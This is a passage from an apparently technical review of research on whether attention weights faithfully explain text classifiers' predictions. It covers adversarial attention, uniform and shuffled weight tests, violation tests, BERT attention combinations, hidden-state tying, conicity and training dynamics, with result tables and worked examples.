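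The simple classifier's results are weaker evidence of faithfulness. The recurrent classifier reads the entire text before it computes the weights, so the pattern of high and low weights can carry information about the class that it has already computed. The adversarial weights may also fail for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. In the model that produced them, the hidden state at "was" may contain evidence from the whole review. The simple classifier has only the word "was" at that position, so a high weight there would be useless even if it had been faithful in the original model.

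For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversarial model on the full training set, with a loss for each text of

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ‖α_b)

The subscript b marks the ordinary model, and a marks the adversary. TVD is the total variation distance between the two models' output probabilities. Training therefore keeps the predictions close while pushing the attention distributions apart, and λ sets the balance between the two. The next table gives the adversary with the best F1 score among those whose average Jensen-Shannon divergence was above 0.4, where the maximum possible is 0.693.

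| Dataset | F1, ordinary model | F1, adversary | Average TVD | Average JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Alternative weights therefore exist for whole models too, but on most datasets they diverge less from the original weights, for a given change in output, than those found by searching text by text. For a phrase praising "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one unrelated word, while the trained adversary still spread its attention over several words. SST was again an exception, because the weights could diverge almost without limit with little harm to the predictions.

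The result is harder to dismiss with a stronger setting of λ. On IMDb, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.691, which means that its weights fell on almost entirely different positions from the ordinary model's. Its F1 score was still 0.888, compared with 0.879 for the classifier trained with uniform weights.

The adversary is a different model with its own hidden states, so the two heatmaps could both be faithful, each to its own model's computation. But the experiment does show that models can predict well with very different heatmaps, so a heatmap can't establish which words every accurate classifier would need. Developers could also use such training to make a model's heatmap deliberately misleading.

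Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed with much of Jain and Wallace's argument. They confirmed that adversarial distributions exist for recurrent classifiers on some tasks and wrote that this should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". They also agreed that it is reasonable to require exclusivity when an explanation has to reveal how inputs lead to outputs. Their main disagreement was about whether every use of attention as an explanation has to meet that standard.

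### One text or two

Some of the dispute may come from the choice of task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) argued that single-text classification is an unusually weak case for attention. With a learned context vector c as the query, the score of a word is

eₜ = cᵀ tanh(Whₜ + b)

After training, the score depends only on the hidden state hₜ, so Vashishth and colleagues likened attention to a gate, a component that computes from a vector how much of that vector to let through. For tasks with two texts, they used the ordinary additive score, with the last hidden state of the second text, such as a question, as the query. The same word can then receive a high weight for one question and a low weight for another.

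They tested the difference by altering the weights in two ways. Some classifiers had uniform weights during both training and testing. Others trained normally and received uniform or shuffled weights only at test time. The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the translation dataset Multi30k, where it gives BLEU, a score for overlap with reference translations.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform throughout | Uniform at test only | Shuffled at test only |
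|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| AG News | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (two sentences) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (two sentences) | 61.1 | −26.6 | −28.7 | −27.6 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

On the first four datasets, which are all single-text tasks, a classifier trained with uniform attention weights loses at most one point. But on IMDb and Yelp, changing the attention weights of an already trained classifier lowers its score by five to eight points. These classifiers rely on their attention weights even though the tasks don't require them. The uniform baseline that Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed can identify such tasks, but it can't establish that a trained model ignores its weights.

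The contrast with sentence pairs is partly due to the architecture. In the basic two-sentence model, only the summary of the first sentence reaches the output layer, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the attention weights. Making the weights uniform removes the second sentence's influence, and accuracy on SNLI drops to 33.9%, about what guessing among three classes would achieve. This shows that the model needs the information in the weights, but a model with another route for the second sentence would probably lose less accuracy.

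Vashishth and colleagues concluded that the weights in single-text classifiers do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. The comparison with a gate doesn't establish this, because a gate that shuts out a hidden state can greatly affect the result. Also, some classifiers, including IRAM, take the query from the text itself instead of using a fixed context vector, so a word's score depends on more than its own hidden state. The gating argument better explains why training can often compensate for missing attention when there is only one text.

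### A weight has no sign

Even an important word may count against the predicted class. Vashishth and colleagues give the example "This is a great movie. Too bad it is not available on home video." The highest weights are on "great", "too" and "bad". Attention weights can't be negative, so a heatmap shows praise and criticism in the same colour. Whether a word counts for or against the class depends on the evidence in its hidden state, which the heatmap doesn't show.

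A test by Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measures how often this misleads a reader. The test takes the word x* with the largest score in an explanation, ignoring the sign, and measures how removing it changes the probability of the predicted class:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

If the score is positive, removing the word should lower the probability, so ΔC should be positive. The test counts a violation when the score and ΔC have opposite signs. For attention weights, a violation means the classifier becomes more confident without the word that has the highest weight. Liu and colleagues averaged the results of three ways of removing words: deleting them, setting their attention weights to zero, and replacing them with a mask symbol.

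The tests covered recurrent and convolutional text classifiers, and models that answer questions about images. The table gives the share of violations for attention weights and for three products of the weights with their gradients.

| Score | Yelp | AG News | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
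| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

In almost a third of the Yelp reviews, the word with the most attention worked against the model's prediction. Across all the non-transformer models, attention weights had an average violation rate of 31%, compared with 43% for random scores and 7% for weight times gradient.

The last two rows of the table suggest that the missing sign, which Liu and colleagues blamed for the violations, is only part of the reason. Multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient still gives only positive scores, yet it reduces violations on AG News from 28% to 7%. Multiplying by the sign alone reduces them only to 18%. The size of the gradient changes which word ranks first, so it may exclude words that have a high weight but hardly any effect. For such words, whether confidence rises or falls slightly is almost accidental.

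Whether removing a word raises or lowers the predicted probability also depends on how the experimenter removes it. In the invented five-word review, the hidden state at "not" has evidence of 1.5 for the positive class. Setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others raises the probability slightly, from 0.836 to 0.841, because 1.5 is below the summary's average of 1.63. Replacing the hidden state with zeros and leaving the other weights alone would lower the probability to 0.78. A violation rate therefore depends on both the explanation and the removal method, which is a good reason to average over several methods, as Liu and colleagues did.

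### Transformer classifiers

A transformer classifier such as BERT has many sets of attention weights rather than a single one for a heatmap to display. The base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and every head computes a distribution of weights for every token. The classifier predicts the class from the final state of a special classification token at the start of the text. A common heatmap shows the weights from this token to all the others, averaged over heads and layers.

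Transformers depend on their attention weights. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in the layers of a fine-tuned BERT, performance dropped substantially, even when the input was a single text. This is unsurprising, because BERT's tokens exchange information only through attention. But weights that are necessary for the computation may still not show which words decided the prediction.

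*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests a language model rather than a classifier. The model is told not to use a particular word, and the paper compares cases in which it obeys with cases in which it uses the word anyway. At the point of decision, where the model was under strong pressure to use the word, average attention to the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The paper describes attention weights as a "routing" signal that does not directly indicate how the model uses information. The attention figures are averages over heads and layers, so individual heads could still differ between the two outcomes.

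*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) examined whether a better way of combining a classifier's attention maps would help. The heads can be averaged, multiplied or reduced to a single head, and the same can be done with the layers. The heatmap can then show the resulting map's weights from the classification token, its weights towards that token, or the mean or maximum of each column. For BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, this gives (2 + 12) × (2 + 12) × 4 = 784 heatmaps of the same prediction.

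To choose among them, Mylonas and colleagues devised a score called ranked faithful truthfulness (RFT). They replace each token in turn with a symbol for an unknown word and record the change in the prediction. For positive importance scores, the formula is

RFT = (1/S) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without token i)] / rᵢ

S is the number of tokens, and rᵢ is the rank of token i, starting with 1 for the most important. The score is high if the tokens at the top of the ranking strongly support the prediction. Where a dataset included words or sentences that people had marked as reasons for the label, Mylonas and colleagues also measured agreement with those markings.

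The table compares the heatmaps with two established methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of a text. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an empty input to the actual one. The ranks are averages among ten variants for BERT, and lower is better.

| Explanation | Average rank, RFT | Average rank, human annotations |
|---|---|---|
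| LIME | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| Usual average of attention weights | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| One combination per dataset | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Best combination for each text | 2.4 | 3.6 |

The usual average did about as well as LIME and somewhat worse than integrated gradients. Choosing a combination for each text produced much better RFT scores, but partly because RFT was also used to choose the combination. With 784 candidates, the highest score for a text will often be good by chance. On human annotations, which were not used in the selection, a single combination for the whole dataset did better than a separate one for each text.

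That single combination also gives a fairer test on RFT, because Mylonas and colleagues chose it once from an initial set of texts and then reused it. It beat integrated gradients in seven of ten comparisons on BERT. Attention in transformers therefore seems to contain information about importance that the usual average partly hides. A fixed combination is also fast to compute. On short social media posts, it took well under a thousandth of a second per text, compared with 0.4 seconds for integrated gradients and 38 seconds for LIME.

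Mylonas and colleagues tried to give attention a sign as well, by using the scores before the softmax function, which can be negative. With the usual averaging, this variant came last in every RFT comparison. Many of its explanations contained only negative numbers. A negative score only means that a token has a low weight compared with the other tokens, and doesn't reliably indicate evidence against the class.

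Other methods get the sign by combining attention with gradients. Generic Attention Explainability, from 2021, does this across all the layers of a transformer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it had a violation rate of 21%, compared with 45% for attention weights alone and 47% for random scores. The tests used transformers that answered questions about images, so the figures may not carry over to text classifiers.

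*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) replaces fixed rules for combining BERT's attention weights with a small neural network, leaving BERT itself unchanged. For each token, the network takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer. In each of the 12 heads, it uses the weight from the classification token to that token and the weight in the opposite direction. The network has one hidden layer of 16 units and 417 parameters in total, and it outputs a number between 0 and 1 for the token's importance.

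Mihaila trained the network on texts with the important words marked. People had marked them in HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, annotated the training sentences for sentiment in SST-2 and the ungrammatical training sentences in CoLA, and two people annotated the test sentences for each. In every test, the network learned from two tasks and marked words in the third. The table compares its agreement with the annotators, measured by F1 score, to that of the best of 13 other methods.

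| Test dataset | Mihaila's network | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.473 | 0.396 |
| CoLA | 0.468 | 0.356 |
| SST-2 | 0.398 | 0.350 |

Among the other methods, Generic Attention Explainability did best on SST-2, tied with a later variant that leaves out uninformative heads. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last hidden layer, did best on the other two datasets. The other methods had to mark a fixed number of tokens per text, such as three in SST-2, while the network could vary the number, which may account for some of its lead.

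The results suggest that patterns across heads contain information about which words people consider important, and that some of this information carries over to new tasks, but they don't establish that BERT used those words. Mihaila chose agreement with people as the standard because removing words to test faithfulness creates unnatural texts, and other parts of a transformer can compensate for the loss. But training on human annotations rewards a network for marking "waste" in a scathing review whether or not BERT's prediction depends on it. The network's 24 inputs don't include the predicted class or the hidden states, so it can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it.

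## What makes attention weights informative about a prediction?

An attention weight can affect a prediction only if the hidden state it multiplies differs from the others. For the recurrent classifiers in most of the 2019 tests, a short derivation makes this precise. Their output layer is linear: it multiplies the summary by a vector θ and adds a constant b, which gives the total evidence z for the positive class. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the constant can move inside the sum:

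z = θ·Σₜ αₜhₜ + b = Σₜ αₜ(θ·hₜ + b) = Σₜ αₜzₜ

The term zₜ = θ·hₜ + b is the evidence the classifier would have if position t received all the attention. The total evidence is therefore the attention-weighted average of the zₜ terms. In 2020, Tutek and Šnajder used this identity to explain why attention weights had done badly in earlier tests. They also applied the sigmoid function to each zₜ to get a probability for every word.

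The identity limits how much a change of weights can achieve. If a distribution β replaces α, the total weight that moves is the total variation distance (TVD) between them. The largest effect comes from moving all of it from the position with the least evidence to the position with the most:

|Σₜ αₜzₜ − Σₜ βₜzₜ| ≤ TVD(α, β) · (max zₜ − min zₜ)

The total variation distance (TVD) between two sets of attention weights never exceeds 1, so if the evidence varies by only 0.2 across a text, changing the weights can change the total by at most 0.2.

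In an invented example, two classifiers read the review "a wonderful film" and both give its three words attention weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. In classifier A, the evidence at the three positions is 1.9, 2.1 and 2.0. In classifier B, it is 0, 2.5 and 0.7.

| Weights on "a", "wonderful", "film" | A: evidence | A: probability | B: evidence | B: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 (original) | 2.07 | 0.89 | 2.07 | 0.89 |
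| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 2.00 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.93 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

Classifiers A and B have identical heatmaps and make the same prediction before the weights are shuffled. In B, the prediction depends on the high weight at "wonderful". In A, putting that weight on any other word would have produced almost the same prediction, so the heatmap explains little about why the review was classified as positive. Shuffling the weights, as Jain and Wallace did, distinguishes the two classifiers.

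### Different rows, same summary

A similar limit applies to maps with several rows, and it doesn't require a linear output layer. Suppose every hidden state lies within a distance r of some common vector c. The summaries from two rows α and β then satisfy

‖s_α − s_β‖ = ‖Σₜ (αₜ − βₜ)(hₜ − c)‖ ≤ 2r · TVD(α, β)

When r is small, two rows of attention weights produce nearly the same summary, even if one row has all its weight on "dull" and the other has all its weight on "not". Thirty such hops would give Lin and colleagues' fully connected layer thirty near-copies of one vector. Two such steps in IRAM would also produce nearly the same summary, because both use the same highway layer.

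A varied map therefore does not prove that a classifier uses its extra capacity. Overlap penalties on attention weights can't rule this case out, since the rows already don't overlap. An experimenter can check for it by measuring the distances between the summaries as well as the overlap between the rows. Small distances would not prove that the extra capacity is unused, because a later layer with large weights could magnify them. IRAM can also get around the limit, because a step can attend to an earlier summary, which the highway layer may have moved far from the hidden states.

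### How information leaks between hidden states

An LSTM classifier is trained to predict the correct class for the whole text, which doesn't particularly require it to keep the evidence from "wonderful" at that word's position. The network can carry strong evidence in its memory to every later word, and a bidirectional LSTM can carry it to the earlier words too. If the input gate at a neutral word is nearly closed and the forget gate is almost fully open, the memory there is almost a copy of the memory at the previous word.

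In his 2022 thesis, Tutek distinguishes two resulting problems. In lateral information leakage, information from neighbouring positions overwhelms a word's own contribution to its hidden state. In vertical information blockage, the gates erase information about the word before it reaches the hidden state. Both make a dark cell in the heatmap weaker evidence that the model used the word printed in it.

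Tutek and Šnajder illustrated the leakage with a sentence from SST. As in classifier A, most words in an ordinary classifier gave nearly the same probability as the full prediction, including words with no sentiment of their own. Plots of these per-word probabilities reveal leakage only when the classifier is confident. If the total evidence is near 0 and every position repeats it, the per-word probabilities are all near 0.5, as they would be for neutral words without leakage.

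The remedy they proposed was a training objective for individual words. One version, called tying, adds a penalty on the distance between each hidden state and the word vector xₜ at the same position:

L = (δ/T) Σₜ ‖hₜ − xₜ‖²

T is the number of words, and δ sets the strength of the tying. Each hidden state must have the same length as its word vector, so Tutek and Šnajder gave each direction of the LSTM 150 entries, which together match the 300 entries of a word vector. Tying penalizes differences between the two, so training favors changing a hidden state only when the change improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty.

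The other version adds masked-word prediction, the task used to pretrain BERT. The program selects 15% of the words and hides most of them, and the model learns to predict each selected word from the encoder's hidden state at that position. This trains the encoder to store word identity, but also to infer words from their neighbours. That may be why Tutek found that masked-word prediction affected attention less than tying did.

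The next table gives results for additive attention, averaged over five runs. F1 is the score with the learned weights, in percent, and the drop is the number of points lost when uniform weights replace them after training.

| Dataset | Words per text | Ordinary: F1 | Drop | Tied: F1 | Drop | Masked words: F1 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | 84.2 | 2.8 | 83.5 | 7.0 | 82.8 | 5.9 |
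| AG News | 31 | 95.9 | 2.3 | 95.0 | 3.3 | 95.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 164 | 90.9 | 9.8 | 91.4 | 39.7 | 91.5 | 76.3 |
| IMDb | 234 | 88.3 | 10.0 | 87.1 | 56.2 | 87.5 | 22.8 |
| Anemia | 1,927 | 92.4 | 21.6 | 91.3 | 31.4 | 89.7 | 35.0 |

Tying lowers normal performance by at most 1.2 points here and makes the classifier much more dependent on its attention weights. On IMDb, making the weights uniform lowers the ordinary classifier's performance by 10.0 points and the tied one's by 56.2. The effect is smaller on short texts, but shuffling the weights shows it more clearly there. On SST, shuffling lowers the ordinary classifier's performance by 5.0 points and the tied one's by 18.0.

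Text length explains part of the difference between datasets. As Tutek points out, uniform weights give a decisive word a smaller share of the attention when the text is longer.

### Does the hidden state still represent its word?

Greater sensitivity to the weights doesn't establish that a hidden state represents the word at its position. Tutek and Šnajder therefore estimated the mutual information between word vectors and hidden states, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They collected up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words, grouped the word vectors into 1,000 clusters and the hidden states into another 1,000, and compared the cluster labels X and H:

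I(X; H) = Σ p(x, h) log [p(x, h) / (p(x)p(h))]

The value is 0 if the clusters are independent. They also trained a residual version as a reference, which adds the word vector to the hidden state. The table gives estimates for the 1,000 most frequent words, along with the average per-word probability. Most words should be close to neutral, so a lower probability is better for interpretation, provided the classifier still predicts well.

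| Dataset | Information: ordinary | Residual | Tied | Per-word probability: ordinary | Residual | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.3 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| AG News | 1.9 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| IMDb | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Anemia | 3.7 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Tying improves both measures on every dataset. The residual version raises mutual information more than tying does on every dataset except IMDb, but on most datasets it hardly changes the per-word probabilities. Mutual information can be high despite leakage because a hidden state can encode its own word and still carry evidence from the rest of the text. An attention weight is therefore informative only if the hidden state holds the word's own evidence and little from elsewhere.

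The evidence is weaker for deeper encoders, which mix information between positions in every layer. On IMDb, the drop under uniform weights shrank from 10.0 points with one LSTM layer to 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. For the tied classifier, it shrank from 56.2 to 51.2 and then 7.6. The masked-word version didn't follow this pattern, with drops of 22.8, 14.5 and 87.1 points. Tutek and Šnajder called these preliminary results far from conclusive.

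*Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (2022) extended the work to several kinds of recurrent network. Tying also raised the share of attention on salient words by 53.6% on average. Tutek identified salient words using a list of 6,800 positive and negative words, so this result concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Per-word probabilities can expose mistakes too. One SST sentence recommends a film to people with a taste for "difficult" films. Every version of the classifier classified it as negative, and Tutek attributes the error to the word "difficult" alone.

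### Is fragility a good sign?

Tutek and Šnajder argued that a classifier whose decisions change easily with its weights is easier to interpret, because fewer alternative heatmaps fit its prediction. The three-word example supports them. Allow the probability to change by up to 0.01, as Jain and Wallace did. Classifier A can then stay within this limit with no weight at all on "wonderful", for instance with everything on "film". Classifier B needs total evidence of at least 1.97, and the best it can do without "wonderful" is 0.7. The weight w on "wonderful" must therefore satisfy

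2.5w + 0.7(1 − w) ≥ 1.97

which requires w to be at least 0.71. Every heatmap that preserves B's prediction has "wonderful" as its darkest word.

However, the size of a drop in F1 is a poor measure of this kind of fragility. On the anemia data, the tied classifier with dot-product attention scored 91.0 with its learned weights and 0 with uniform ones. The formula for the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

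where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F1 is 0 only if the classifier correctly identifies no positive text at all. Since the result is an average of five runs, this must have happened in all five. Even random guessing would find some of the positive texts, so a score of 0 suggests that the evidence fell below the decision threshold for practically every text.

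A small bias in the neutral words could cause this. Suppose each discharge summary has 1,927 words, and one of them provides evidence of +10 in chronic cases, the positive class, or −10 in acute ones. All other words have evidence of −0.1. Normal attention finds the decisive word, and the classifier is right every time. Uniform attention gives

chronic: (10 − 1,926 × 0.1) / 1,927 = −0.095

acute: (−10 − 1,926 × 0.1) / 1,927 = −0.105

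Both totals are negative, so the classifier predicts "acute" for every patient and its F1 is 0. Yet every chronic case has a higher total than every acute one, and a threshold of −0.1 would separate them perfectly. If the neutral words had evidence of +0.1 instead, the classifier would predict "chronic" for everyone, and its F1 would be 67 if the classes were the same size. A trivial difference in the neutral words would therefore change the drop in F1 from 100 points to 33.

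The IMDb result may have the same cause. The tied classifier's F1 falls from 87.1 to 30.9 under uniform weights. A coin flip would score about 50 on two classes of equal size, so at least some of the runs probably predicted "negative" for most reviews. On the diabetes data, every change to the weights reduced F1 to 0. Tutek and Šnajder attributed this to the very small number of words that reliably indicate the positive class, which fits the example above.

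The 2022 work added the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (1 or 0), which reflects changes in confidence even when the predicted class stays the same. After the weights were altered, the F1 score was on average 0.14 lower and the Brier score 0.07 higher with tying than without it.

The Brier score avoids the arbitrary jump in the anemia example, where it is 0.249 whether the neutral words have evidence of −0.1 or +0.1. But a classifier that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores almost the same, 0.25, so the Brier score doesn't show that the patients are still ranked perfectly. The area under the ROC curve would show this, because it is the probability that a random positive text has more evidence than a random negative one, which is 1 in the example. Choosing a new threshold for the altered weights on validation texts would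 also separate lost information from a shifted output.

Fragility also concerns positions rather than words. An LSTM could gather all its evidence in the hidden state at the final full stop and leave every other hidden state neutral. Its prediction would then depend heavily on the weight at the full stop. The heatmap would correctly identify the decisive hidden state but would not show which words mattered. Tying discourages this by requiring the hidden state at the full stop to stay close to the vector for a full stop.

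### Spreading the hidden states apart

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, approached the problem through the directions of the hidden states. They measured conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them:

conicity = (1/m) Σₜ cos(hₜ, h̄)

Here m is the number of words and h̄ is the mean hidden state. A conicity near 1 means that the hidden states form a narrow cone, so any weighted average of them also lies in that cone. Ordinary LSTMs had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 on the datasets tested.

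These values should be compared with a baseline that depends on text length, because each vector is part of the mean it is compared with. For m perpendicular vectors of equal length, the conicity is 1/√m, which is 0.23 for a 19-word sentence and 0.02 for a 2,000-word discharge summary. These figures are close to the 0.25 and 0.02 that Mohankumar and colleagues found for random directions on SST and the medical datasets.

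Conicity is only an indirect guide to whether the weights matter, since the identity depends on θ·hₜ. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but with an output vector θ = (0, 3) their evidence is +3 and −3. Conversely, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but with θ = (1, 1) their evidence is the same, +1.

Mohankumar and colleagues built two encoders with lower conicity. The Orthogonal LSTM computes a provisional state ĥₜ and removes the part that points in the same direction as the sum u of the earlier hidden states:

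hₜ = ĥₜ − [(ĥₜ·u) / (u·u)] u

The Diversity LSTM uses the same equations as an ordinary LSTM but adds the conicity to the training loss, with a coefficient of 0.5 for most datasets. The next table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of an ordinary LSTM and a classifier that applies attention to words without any context.

| Dataset | Conicity: LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Accuracy: LSTM | Diversity LSTM | No context |
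|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 |
| IMDb | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.29 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 95.60 | 95.40 | 92.85 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.73 | 92.90 | 87.88 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.09 | 88.54 | 90.09 | 88.27 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.31 | 91.99 | 85.39 |

On most of these datasets, the Diversity LSTM loses less than one point. But on SST it does no better than the classifier without context, and on IMDb it does only 0.25 points better. On these two datasets, the training may have made the weights more informative by giving up most of what the encoder had gained from context. On Yelp and Amazon reviews, the model kept most of that gain.

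Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the earlier tests. Shuffling the weights changed the outputs of both new models significantly, but on several datasets it changed the ordinary LSTM's outputs very little. When they removed hidden states in order of attention, the new models' decisions also changed after far fewer removals than the LSTM's.

Another test used a separate program, trained to select a small set of words from which the classifier could still make its prediction. On IMDb, the ordinary LSTM gave 47% of its attention to the selected words, which were 22% of all words. The Diversity LSTM gave 76% of its attention to 17% of the words. Across eight datasets, attention to the selected words was 54% higher on average in the Diversity LSTM than in the ordinary one.

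This average must be corrected for the size of the sets, which also changed. Dividing the share of attention by the share of words gives a concentration of 2.2 for the ordinary LSTM on IMDb and 4.5 for the Diversity LSTM. On Amazon, the concentration fell from 2.1 to 1.7 because the selected sets grew from 16% to 24% of the words. It stayed at about 3.1 on the anemia data and rose on the other six datasets.

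Attention weights also agreed better with gradients. On Yelp, their Pearson correlation rose from 0.55 to 0.79, although on SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. Mohankumar and colleagues avoided Kendall's τ because unimportant words add noise to it.

On Yelp, the ordinary LSTM placed 28.6% of its attention on punctuation marks, which made up 11.0% of the tokens, while the Diversity LSTM placed 3.1% on them. Mohankumar and colleagues treated attention to punctuation as implausible, and suggested that the hidden states at punctuation marks might summarise the whole context. If so, the ordinary LSTM's weights could have accurately reflected the importance of the hidden states while misleading readers about the importance of the words.

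### Giving each word its own factor

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder alone and added a factor for each word in the vocabulary. If gₜ is the factor for the word at position t, the summary becomes

s = Σₜ αₜgₜhₜ

A word's factor is the same wherever the word occurs, so the summary depends less on context. In the simplest version, linear task-scaling, the classifier learns one number for each word and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's vector. Another version learns a separate number for every entry, and a third applies a small convolutional network to the scaled vector.

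This changes what a heatmap of αₜ leaves out. The evidence from a position is now αₜgₜ(θ·hₜ), so a word with a large weight may contribute little if its factor is small. The factors don't have to be positive either, so they can reverse a word's effect. Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore tested the plain weights and also the weights multiplied by their gradients. With a linear output layer and two classes, the gradient is

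∂z/∂αₜ = gₜ(θ·hₜ)

and multiplying by αₜ gives exactly the evidence from that position. In an ordinary classifier gₜ is 1 and the product is αₜ(θ·hₜ). This helps to explain why weight times gradient did so much better than weight alone in the tests by Serrano and Smith and by Liu and colleagues: it includes the part of the computation that the heatmap omits.

The table gives averages across five encoders and five datasets for additive attention with and without linear task-scaling. In these tests, Chrysostomou and Aletras removed words from the text itself and reran the classifier.

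| Ranking | Decisions changed by removing the top word, without scaling | With scaling | Share of words removed before the decision changes, without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 8.4% | 7.3% | 44% | 39% |
| Weight × gradient | 11.7% | 14.0% | 32% | 17% |

With task-scaling, the attention weight alone became slightly worse at identifying the single most important word and slightly better at ranking the rest. The ranking improved greatly only when it combined the attention weight with the gradient. In discharge summaries, this combined ranking needed about 44 words to change a decision with scaling and 220 without it. Task-scaling can therefore make attention-based explanations more faithful while keeping predictive performance similar, but readers who look only at αₜ get little of the benefit.

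Chrysostomou and Aletras also found that scaled attention times gradient beat three methods that don't use attention in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those three methods to classifiers without scaling. In most cases, scaling also made decisions change sooner under the other methods, so some of the advantage came from the scaled classifiers' decisions being easier to change. The same caution applies to the tied and Diversity LSTMs. Their results are evidence that developers can build classifiers with more informative weights, but they don't make an existing classifier's heatmap more reliable.

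### When does training find the decisive words?

Ordinary training often leads attention to words that indicate the class, even though the labels don't identify those words. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2021), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, proved this for a simple case. Each text contains one topic word, which determines the class, and m other words chosen at random from a much larger vocabulary. The classifier has no encoder, so attention applies directly to the word vectors, which carry no information from other positions.

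For a positive text, training raises z. The effect of a word's vector on z is

∂z/∂hₜ = αₜθ

The topic word occurs much more often than any of the others, so its vector is the first to move in a useful direction. The earlier formula for the effect of a score then applies: the score rises once the word's evidence exceeds the average. A higher score increases its weight, and a higher weight makes both the vector and the score change faster. Starting from a vector and scores near 0, Lu and colleagues derived a fixed relation between the score e of the topic word and the length of its vector v (scaled by the length of the query):

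‖v‖ = √(2[e + (exp(e) − 1)/m])

With 20 other words, a score of 1 corresponds to a length of 1.47, and a score of 3 to a length of 2.81. A high weight therefore goes with a vector that training has moved far. This relation holds for any classifier that receives the summary. Lu and colleagues proved that if the classifier is linear and fixed, with linearly independent vectors for the classes, training leads attention to the topic word in every text and brings the loss towards 0.

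If the topic word's initial vector points in an unhelpful direction, the word's score falls at first, which slows the correction. In simulations, the score later recovered. Simpler output layers also led to higher scores for the topic words, because a more flexible layer could reduce the errors itself, leaving less for attention to learn.

Real sentences have no single topic word, and on SST Lu and colleagues observed several words competing for attention. The word "best" occurred in 128 training texts, 103 of them positive, while "powerful" occurred in 36, all positive. Early in training, "best" received more attention because it occurred more often. Later its score fell and "powerful" overtook it. Heatmaps of the same sentence from different stages of training could therefore highlight different words. Across the dataset, attention shifted during training from frequent words to words that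 more reliably indicated one class.

In *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, Sun and Lu (2020) also studied the updates during training. They described each word by a polarity score and an attention score, which measures the word's global significance, and discussed conditions that make attention more or less interpretable. It is important to separate the two scores for the same reason as in the identity, where a weight determines how much a position counts and the evidence determines in which direction.

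More recent theory confirms parts of this account for simplified models. In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) analysed one attention layer with a linear output. After a single training step, the word vectors align with the output vector in proportion to how often the words occur. Training the query to convergence then makes attention select the words that predict the label. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) likewise finds that the query aligns with the hidden signal within the first two training steps.

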